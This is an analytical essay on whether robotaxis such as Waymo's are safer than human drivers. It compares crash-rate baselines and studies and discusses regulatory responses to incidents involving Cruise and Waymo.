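Kalra's testimony cites estimates that a shared automated car could cost 30% to 90% less per mile than owning a car or taking a taxi. The National Academies expect extra driving for other reasons, such as passengers working or relaxing on the way, people switching from other forms of transport, and cars travelling empty. They cite a 2019 estimate by Taiebat and colleagues that household car travel could rise by 2% to 47%.

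If cars are only 10% safer per mile, an 11% rise in travel would cancel the benefit, and a 47% rise would mean about 32% more deaths than before (0.9 × 1.47 ≈ 1.32). Travel would have to quadruple to cancel the benefit of cars that are 75% safer. RAND's model has an input for increased travel, but a regulator who allows cars at the 10% threshold has very little margin if travel grows more than expected.

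However, extra travel also has benefits. Kalra notes that 65% of Americans with disabilities drive, compared with 88% of other Americans, and a journey that someone could not make before is worth some risk to them. If the new passengers are elderly people who would otherwise drive themselves, the gain in safety could also be larger than average, because drivers over 85 are almost four times as likely to die in a crash as those aged 55 to 64.

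### Positive Trust Balance

If proof can come only from deployment, a regulator has to decide what to accept instead before launch. Koopman and Wagner propose Positive Trust Balance, under which the developer must have good reason to expect a positive risk balance but does not need conclusive statistics. In return, the developer accepts stricter duties after launch.

The approach has four parts. Before launch, the developer tests and simulates the car as thoroughly as practicable. It also follows established engineering standards, such as not validating software on the data used to train it. After launch, the developer monitors near misses and other warning signs and corrects their causes without waiting for several deaths. The fourth part is a safety culture strong enough that the company does all this even when it is expensive.

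Koopman and Wagner explain why the duties after launch matter. They imagine a developer that builds simulations from 100 million miles of recorded driving. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those recordings. If there are a thousand kinds of such events, about 370 will be missing, and cars in service will meet one of the missing kinds about every 270,000 miles. Most may be harmless, but the developer can't know that beforehand.

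Limiting the size of the fleet reduces the harm if the cars prove less safe than expected. Kalra proposed something similar in 2017, when manufacturers wanted to raise the limit on cars exempt from federal safety standards from 2,500 a year to as many as 100,000. Regulators could start with a small number and allow more once the cars had proved safe. If 2,500 cars each drove 30,000 miles a year, human drivers would cause about 0.8 deaths and 60 injuries over the same distance. A fleet twice as dangerous would cause less than one extra death on average, and 120 injuries would be enough to reveal the problem within the year. With 100,000 cars, the same mistake would cause about 34 extra deaths. The smaller fleet could not reveal a 10% difference in safety, but it would reveal the most harmful errors.

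The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* divides the idea into five stages, starting with safety drivers and ending with full commercial service. Each stage limits fleet size, area, hours and weather. To advance, a company has to meet standards for collisions. It also has to meet standards for unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews, which happen often enough to measure in a small fleet.

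Safety culture is the hardest part for a regulator to check. Investigators identified Uber's failings only after Herzberg's death, and a company with a poor culture can still write a good safety case. Fleet limits and compulsory reporting protect the public even when a regulator misjudges the company, so regulators should rely on them more than on the company's promises. These measures also have to continue after the fleet has grown, because every software update changes the car the regulator approved, and no developer can feasibly test each update over hundreds of millions of miles before releasing it.

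## Waymo's crash record and the human baseline

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. RAND's shortest test for deaths requires 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars had almost reached that distance, but they had been in two fatal crashes. Injury crashes are more common, so they allow a clearer comparison. According to Waymo's published figures, its cars had 82% fewer of them than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

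Waymo knows how far its cars have driven and records nearly every collision, however minor. Nobody has comparable records for human drivers, so researchers have to estimate the human crash rate from police files and traffic data, and how they do so can change the result considerably.

### Which crashes to count

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, and companies even reported parking-gate arms that came down on their cars. Human drivers call the police only for more serious crashes, and they often don't report those either.

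Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this by reading the reports one by one and asking whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They covered crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

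| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Only those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The IIHS result is 68%, and the other two percentages follow from the study's counts. The researchers included the doubtful cases to avoid favouring Waymo. They also checked their judgement by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports, which they found in 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. This suggests they counted some Waymo crashes that would never have reached a police database.

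Waymo's researchers instead add the human crashes that are missing from police files. They divide the police figure by 0.68 because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower than the human rate with the correction and 74% lower without it. The NHTSA estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

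The severity of the crashes matters too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving. Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. In the latest figures, the reduction is 82% for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, 95% for crashes in which the Waymo's airbag deployed, and 95% for crashes with a serious injury or death.

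Airbag deployment is a useful measure because there is little dispute about whether an airbag deployed. Waymo doesn't correct the human airbag figures for unreported crashes, since no estimate exists, so the true reduction may be somewhat larger. In June 2025, Waymo changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). These matter most for safety, but they also tend to be the outcomes on which Waymo's results look best. Figures for minor collisions are still available in publicly downloadable files.

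Comparisons can also easily use the wrong unit. When two cars collide, the police record one crash involving two vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look about three-quarters more dangerous than they are.

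### Matching the streets

Human crash rates vary widely between cities. The human baseline that Waymo uses for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are close, at 0.67 and 0.56, so its reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. A company could therefore improve its apparent record by expanding in cities where people crash more.

Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, built the human crash rates from state crash records and estimates of miles driven. They included only passenger vehicles and the types of road that Waymo used, so they left out freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, matched vehicle types, road types and locations in the same way for Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

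A citywide average for human drivers can still be a misleading baseline, because robotaxis go where the passengers are. Suppose people have 8 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 on the outskirts, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their city average is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, people with the same split would have 6.2 crashes per million miles. A fleet with 4 would have a crash rate 25% above the city average but 35% below the rate for people driving in the same places.

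Chen and colleagues developed a "dynamic benchmark" for Waymo that makes this adjustment. It divides the map into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate according to how many miles Waymo drove there. Waymo publishes the mileage for each cell, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues based its human crash rates on whole urban areas, which makes a large difference in San Francisco. The baseline includes Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo drove almost entirely in San Francisco itself. Against that baseline, Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and 76% fewer crashes with injuries. The study put the human rate for injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's own estimate of the human rate is more than three times as high, at about 4.56, even without the correction for unreported crashes.

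The dynamic benchmark is the fairer comparison, since a taxi in the middle of San Francisco doesn't drive on quiet suburban roads. But Waymo's result for the city depends heavily on it. A sceptic could instead compare Waymo's own injury rate there, which includes alleged minor injuries, with the uncorrected IIHS rate for the whole urban area. The reduction would then be 47%, which is still substantial but far below 90%.

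Some differences between Waymo's driving and human driving remain even with good maps. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data are yearly averages, so nobody can match the two by time of day. Teoh and colleagues report that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

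Differences in speed limits may tilt the comparison in Waymo's favour. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. These are shares of crashes, not of driving, and the police data lack a speed limit for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. Still, they suggest that the IIHS baseline, even without freeways, includes many fast roads that Waymo rarely used.

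### The results and their uncertainty

Waymo's researchers, insurers and a reinsurance company have all compared its cars with human drivers.

| Study | Who did it | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Kusano study | Waymo | 7.1 million | 55% in police-reported crashes, 80% in injury crashes |
| Claims study | Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in bodily injury claims |
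| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | 50 million | 68% in police-reportable crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
| Latest website figures | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in crashes with serious injury or death |

IIHS gives a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction in its main result. In the latest injury figure, Waymo's cars were in about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 expected from the human baseline, a reduction of about 82%. With that many crashes, the range due to chance alone is about 79% to 85%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction is 74%, which is outside that range, so the choice of human baseline now matters more than chance.

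The estimate for serious injuries and deaths is less certain because it involves only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 in the human baseline. By the same method, the reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get one. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

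None of these studies is fully independent of Waymo. IIHS took its crash reports from the federal database, but Waymo wrote the reports, sometimes with passages blacked out, and supplied the mileage. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for such studies. IIHS's main contribution is its independent judgement of which crashes to count.

Only very large errors in Waymo's data could reverse the result. Its injury rate would equal the human one if it had driven only about 48 million miles instead of 271 million, or if it had hidden about 840 injury crashes. Most of those crashes would presumably have involved other drivers, passengers, police officers or hospitals that could have reported them.

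An overall reduction in harm can hide an increase for one group of road users, as in Goodall's example of the extra pedestrian deaths. Waymo's figures show no sign of such an increase in injuries.

| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

On these numbers, the fleet also meets the condition that Bonnefon and colleagues proposed to the European Commission, that no category of road user should face greater risk. The IIHS evidence is less clear for cyclists. Waymo had three reportable crashes with them in 50 million miles, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers. But with so few crashes, the true rate could be from 62% lower to almost four times the human rate.

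The reductions are largest for crashes that a driver can do most to prevent. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 97% fewer involving only its own car. The reduction was 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which made up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. A driver has limited control over being hit from behind, and this happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

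These results also help compare Waymo's cars with the British and United Nations standard of a careful and competent driver, whose crash rate nobody has measured. On Waymo's figures, careful drivers would need fewer than a fifth of the average number of injury crashes to match its cars. It is hard to believe that they have so few, because careless drivers also hit careful ones.

Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but only to test how well its cars avoid particular collisions. The company says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such a driver.

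### Newer cars, easier roads and empty seats

Part of Waymo's lower crash rate may come from its cars being newer than the average American car, an advantage Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Driving on easier roads can also lower a crash rate.

The insurance study makes it possible to estimate how much the newer cars contribute. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, which other people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest vehicles, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

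Most of Waymo's reduction in claims remains when it is compared only with people driving the newest cars. If drivers in general have 100 bodily injury claims over a given distance, Waymo has 8. That is 90% below the figure for people driving the newest cars, so they must have about 80. Newer cars, together with any difference between the people who buy them and everyone else, therefore account for about 20 of the 92 bodily injury claims avoided. For property damage, they account for about 14 of 88.

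Liability claims also partly reflect who was at fault. If another driver hits a stopped robotaxi, Waymo's insurer usually pays nothing. This is probably one reason the reductions in claims are larger than the reductions in the crash studies, which count every crash regardless of who caused it.

Tesla's figures for driver assistance show how crash comparisons can mislead without careful matching. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to supervise it and take over when necessary. For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it. It gave the American average as one per 702,000 miles, which makes Autopilot look ten times as safe as ordinary driving.

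But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. Suppose drivers have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 4 on other roads, whether or not the software is on. If 90% of the miles driven with the software are on motorways, the crash rate with it is 1.3 per million miles. If only 30% of the miles driven without it are on motorways, the rate without it is 3.1. The software then appears to prevent 58% of crashes even though it prevents none.

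In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023), Noah Goodall examined Tesla's earlier reports, which implied 43% fewer crashes with Autopilot than in Teslas with simpler safety features. After Goodall allowed for Autopilot being used more on motorways, the reduction was only 10%. Adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would also raise the reported crash rates by 11%. Goodall could not compare these rates directly with the general public's because Tesla had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

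Even perfectly matched Autopilot figures would not measure how often the computer would crash on its own, because the person driving with it prevents some of its crashes. Tesla also runs robotaxis, but an IIHS spokesman said in January 2026 that there was not enough data to draw any conclusions about them or about those of Zoox, another American competitor.

Waymo's cars also have an advantage in injury comparisons because they often carry nobody. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved an empty robotaxi. Six of those 31 involved more than property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 with somebody on board. Koopman would expect robotaxis to do about a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis even if they crashed equally often, because they carry an average of about half a person rather than one and a half.

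Empty seats in Waymo's cars cannot explain most of the reduction in injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car, and crashes in which one deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did. Waymo also counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other vehicles, which empty seats in its own cars do not prevent.

Waymo's injury crash rate depends heavily on whether miles driven without a passenger are counted. A private car trip almost always takes someone where they want to go, but a robotaxi also drives empty to its next passenger. If 42% of Waymo's miles are empty, a figure City Journal takes from a New York report, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become about 1.16 per million miles with a passenger. The reduction compared with private driving is then 69% instead of 82%. The rate per mile with a passenger is arguably the better figure for a city that wants to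 know how much harm results from getting its residents around.

### Is the question still open?

The transport writer David Zipper drew on interviews with independent researchers to argue that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer than human drivers (*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Bloomberg, January 2026). Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, said that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Liu also said it was unfair to compare Waymo's cars with human driving in general, because the cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less.

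In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Kelsey Piper replied that Zipper had confused robotaxis in general with Waymo in particular. A city decides whether to license a specific company, and one company's poor record is weak evidence about another. Piper compared Zipper's reasoning to judging airliners by the crashes of small private planes. Zipper had also pointed out that robotaxis make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater. Piper answered that the important comparison is between how often they make such mistakes and how often they avoid the mistakes people make.

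For injuries, Piper was right about Waymo, and the IIHS study published six months later strengthened the case. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which announced the results, the institute's president, David Harkey, said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". Liu's point about slow streets is a good reason not to extend the result to freeways. But Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same places, excluding freeways, rather than with human driving in general.

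Several of Zipper's other points remain valid. Waymo's staff give the cars remote help in unusual situations, so the crash record reflects their work too, and it might be worse if the company had far fewer of them for each car. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that companies should disclose how much remote help their cars receive. An outside audit found that Waymo's programme follows good industry practice.

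Liu and Koopman also objected to combining miles driven by different software versions. Koopman suggested restarting the mileage count after each major update, because a bad update could suddenly make the cars dangerous. Waymo replies that splitting the data by version makes differences harder to detect, as it would for any safety technology.

Waymo's cars drove roughly 16 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars would have about 11 at their usual rate. So even if the mileage count restarted with each new software version, a month would be enough to tell whether that version has many more injury crashes than the old one. A month is far too short to compare deaths, and a company would want to detect a dangerous update within days.

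Zipper's last argument was that extra travel could cancel the gain in safety per mile. Waymo answers that it would have to increase driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. This understates Waymo's case, because a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five times the distance it replaced before it caused as many as human drivers did.

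### New York's professional drivers

An average that includes drunk drivers and teenagers may be the wrong baseline for a taxi service. A passenger who takes a robotaxi might otherwise have taken an Uber, whose driver is usually sober and experienced. In July 2026 Open Plans, an advocacy group, and a research programme at Hunter College in New York compared Waymo with the city's taxis and ride-hail cars. Open Plans reported in *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* that robotaxis might cause more serious crashes than professional drivers do.

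Researchers found three Waymo crashes with a death or serious injury in about 220 million miles nationwide. New York's for-hire vehicles had 16 in 1.75 billion miles. That comes to 0.014 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.009 for the for-hire drivers, so Waymo's rate was about 1.5 times as high. Waymo's rate for all injury crashes was lower, at 0.71 per million miles compared with 2.15 for the for-hire drivers.

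An opinion piece in City Journal, a policy magazine, criticized the report in detail. Waymo had so few crashes that its confidence interval ran from 0.003 to 0.040, which included the entire interval for the for-hire drivers. The report itself acknowledged that Waymo's true rate might be no worse than the for-hire drivers'.

One of the three crashes is also weak evidence about Waymo's driving. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes how a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a queue of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killing somebody in another car. That car then bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. Leaving out such crashes only for Waymo would be unfair, since human drivers also get hit while waiting at red lights. But because the rate is based on only three crashes, leaving this one out would lower it by a third.

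The more serious problem was that the report defined serious injury differently for the two groups. For all New York drivers, it used a broad category that included concussions and fractures, which gave about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one. For taxis and ride-hail cars, it used a city category limited to life-threatening or permanently disabling injuries, which gave 16 serious crashes, 15 of them fatal. Taken literally, the figures mean that almost every serious crash involving taxi and ride-hail drivers killed someone. They also make these drivers about 14 times as safe as typical drivers, even though they had slightly more injury crashes overall.

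City Journal recalculated the for-hire figure, assuming that these drivers have the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as everyone else. On that assumption, they would have had about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and Waymo's rate would be about one-eighth of theirs. This estimate is rough too, because the broad New York category may not match the police category that Waymo uses.

The researchers have since retracted their safety comparison. According to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, they cited discrepancies in the city's data on serious and fatal crashes and in its definitions. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's preliminary record "encouraging", though it still calls for robotaxi companies to compare themselves with professional drivers before they get a licence.

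Comparing Waymo's cars with taxi and ride-hail drivers is reasonable, but the data are poor. Waymo says no public source gives crashes and miles for taxis or ride-hail cars across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined company and regulatory records to compare robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco. It found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the human benchmark, while test cars with safety drivers crashed at about the same rate as Uber drivers.

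### What the record shows about deaths

According to Zipper, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either. In the second, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was waiting for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got one death per 64 million miles. The rate for American drivers is about one per 80 million miles, so Waymo's appeared to be higher.

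This calculation compares deaths nationally with every fatal crash that a Waymo car was in, and a crash with several vehicles counts once for each vehicle. A closer comparison uses the IIHS data, in which human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles, and about six over the 271 million it had driven by June 2026.

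Waymo's record showed only two fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that Waymo is safer is weaker than the 6% suggests, because the IIHS baseline includes faster roads than Waymo mostly used, and crashes at higher speeds are more often fatal. If New York's retracted figures are roughly right, professional drivers there have about the same rate of fatal crashes as Waymo.

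At least one more person has died since then. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man in August, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Such a crash would count against Waymo under its own method, because its car made contact.

Some indirect evidence is encouraging. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In real traffic, serious injuries have fallen by more than minor ones, the opposite of what would happen if Waymo prevented many minor crashes but caused a few severe ones. But Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers will wear seat belts less often, which would make crashes deadlier. In the IIHS sample, 5 of the 33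 occupied cars had somebody unbelted.

Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At its early 2026 pace, the company would need almost nine more years to drive that far, or about three if its total mileage doubled every year.

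## Robotaxi incidents and the limits of a net count

Regulators may act against a robotaxi company even if it reports a low crash rate. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 and barred Waymo's from its freeways in 2026. In between, federal officials investigated Waymo because its cars drove past stopped school buses. In each case the authorities were responding to particular faults, and their stated reasons did not include a comparison with human drivers. Koopman and Widen think regulators need to look at such faults because some of the remaining harm can be unacceptable even when total harm falls. Defenders of robotaxis reply that restrictions can cause more deaths than they prevent.

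### Cruise and the woman under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, which is sensible after a minor collision. But the woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

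California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, declaring the cars unsafe for public operation and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown officials video of the first impact but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December.

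Shortly before the crash, Cruise had claimed that its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. The DMV did not address that claim in its grounds for the suspension, which was justified even if the claim was true. A regulator gets most of its evidence about crashes from the company, so if the company withholds the worst part of one crash, its favourable statistics also become less credible.

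Koopman and Widen chose not to use the crash as an example because investigators were still establishing the facts, but noted that it might raise a question of how to divide the blame. The driver who fled was mainly to blame for the collision, but the robotaxi alone caused the dragging. Engineers Cruise hired to study the crash concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

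Counting only the crashes a fleet is to blame for can miss crashes it causes. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that brakes so unexpectedly that other drivers run into it twice as often as they run into human-driven cars. The law would blame the driver behind every time, yet the fleet would be causing extra crashes. They therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it is to blame for and on all the crashes it is in. They also want developers to analyse what could go wrong after an emergency manoeuvre such as stopping in a lane, as Cruise's engineers needed to do for pulling over.

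### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops and extends its stop arm, drivers behind it must stop, and on most roads so must oncoming drivers, because children may be about to cross. In 2025 Waymo's cars began passing stopped buses in Austin and Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation. According to *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, a Skeptic essay that defends robotaxis, Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for the bus and then drive on while the arm was still out. The essay adds that Waymo issued a voluntary recall, but Austin officials reported further incidents after a software update.

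The investigation concerned a traffic offence and a possible defect, neither of which depends on how human drivers behave. Skeptic points out that people illegally pass stopped buses by the thousands and asks how the rates compare. Comparing them requires knowing how many stopped buses each kind of driver meets, and miles driven are a poor guide to that. But even if people illegally passed 1 stopped bus in 100 and robotaxis only 1 in 200, Waymo should still repair the fault, because it knows the cause and one update can correct every car.

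The school district's police said that nearly all the human drivers they caught passing a bus did not do it again, whereas Waymo's cars kept doing it. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because the same software drives the whole fleet and encounters far more buses than any one person does. But it does show that the first repair had failed.

None of this affected Waymo's injury figures, because the cars had not hit any children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet passes 100 stopped buses a year and one pass in 10,000 injures a child. The expected harm is one injured child per century, so the recorded harm in any given year will almost certainly be zero. If the fleet grows a hundredfold, the expected harm becomes one child a year. A positive risk balance, as the German ethics commission defined it, concerns expected harm, so it should include this danger from the start,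 whereas a crash count leaves it out until somebody gets hurt. Part of Koopman and Widen's complaint is therefore about crash counts, not the criterion itself.

In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a Californian school, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child, who reportedly had minor injuries. Waymo said its simulation suggested that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed, but federal investigators still opened an inquiry.

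Koopman objects that in Waymo's model, an attentive driver starts to respond only once a conflict is visible. He would also ask whether the car had already slowed down because of where it was. A small reduction would have been enough. Braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed, here at least 17² − 6², or 253, so the same braking would have stopped any car that began at just under 16 miles per hour. The robotaxi may well have reacted faster than a person could and still have been going about one mile per hour too fast to stop in time.

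### California's freeways

Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with roadworks. It paused freeway rides in several cities in May 2026, and recalled 3,871 vehicles after 13 incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones on freeways. Nobody was hurt. Waymo resumed the rides later that year.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety", which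 the agency based on cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working. Earlier restrictions and repairs had not stopped these incursions.

Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return to the freeways. The company replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

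The DMV's statement does not mention crash rates or human drivers. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would not have settled the matter, because the human baseline used to calculate it excludes freeways. There was no published net count for the driving that the DMV restricted, so the incidents could not be weighed against one.

The freeway case comes closest to a risk transfer, because someone repairing a road at night gains nothing from a passenger's quicker ride to the airport. But people also drive into roadworks, some of them drunk, and the DMV published no figures showing whether Waymo's cars did so more often, so the workers' risk may have risen or fallen. It was unusual for three cars to make the same mistake at the same closure. If one copy of the software misreads the cones, other copies will probably misread them too.

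Koopman and Widen described a similar hypothetical case in 2024. Automated cars keep crashing at emergency scenes, and public pressure forces the manufacturer to update the software before anybody knows whether human drivers do worse there. A regulator who waited for that comparison would leave emergency crews or road workers exposed while the data was collected.

### Meeting every threshold

Koopman proposes replacing a single total with "satisficing", an idea the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the middle of the last century. Optimising means choosing the option with the best score, such as the lowest weighted sum of harms, while satisficing means setting a minimum standard for each concern and accepting any option that meets them all. A car passes only if each kind of harm stays within its own limit, so a very low level of one harm cannot make up for too much of another. Koopman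 compares this to being shut in a room, where extra air doesn't help somebody who has no water.

He proposes at least eight thresholds for automated vehicles.

| Concern | Threshold | Incident that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No worse than comparable human-driven vehicles | None of them directly |
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver | The child near the school |
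| Risk transfer | No substantive rise in risk for an identifiable group | Possibly the freeway closures |
| Unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | Cruise, school buses, freeways |
| Road rules | Breaks them only when circumstances justify it | School buses |
| Negligence | Nothing that could cost a person their licence | Cruise, school buses |
| Standards | Follows the industry's safety and security standards | None of them directly |
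| Whole transport system | No increase in harm per head of population | None of them directly |

Koopman's eight thresholds explain the regulators' behaviour much better than a net count does, though that doesn't prove the regulators were right. Several of the thresholds overlap, and the school bus fault alone breaches three. None of them covers the DMV's complaint that Cruise had misled officials, although Koopman and Widen included transparency in their earlier list.

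The negligence threshold is open to dispute. Koopman and Widen note that courts do not excuse a driver for one crash because of a good record, and that saving a thousand lives earns nobody a "coupon for one free homicide". This is a good reason to make a company pay full damages when its car runs a red light and kills someone, but a weaker reason to take the whole fleet off the road, since a court can order damages without stopping the other cars. A pattern of running red lights is a stronger reason, because the company then has a defect to repair.

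Thresholds also don't avoid the problem of weights as completely as Koopman suggests. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year.

| | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Car A | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Car B | 45 | 38 | 83 |

Minimising total deaths means choosing Car A. If no group may become less safe, only Car B is allowed, and 31 more people die each year to spare four pedestrians. That rule implicitly gives very high weight to pedestrians' safety. Koopman's wording forbids only a "substantive" rise in risk, which might allow Car A. But to decide whether two extra deaths are substantive, a regulator must again weigh one group's safety against another's.

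### Ten thousand schoolchildren

In Koopman's main thought experiment, which is deliberately extreme, every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that had just run a red light. He asks whether the headlines would be about the 30,000 lives saved or about lawbreaking robotaxis killing 10,000 schoolchildren. His 2024 paper with Widen has a milder version, in which total deaths halve but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

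He is surely right about the headline. That doesn't settle whether the cars would be wrong, and the example combines several things that might make them wrong.

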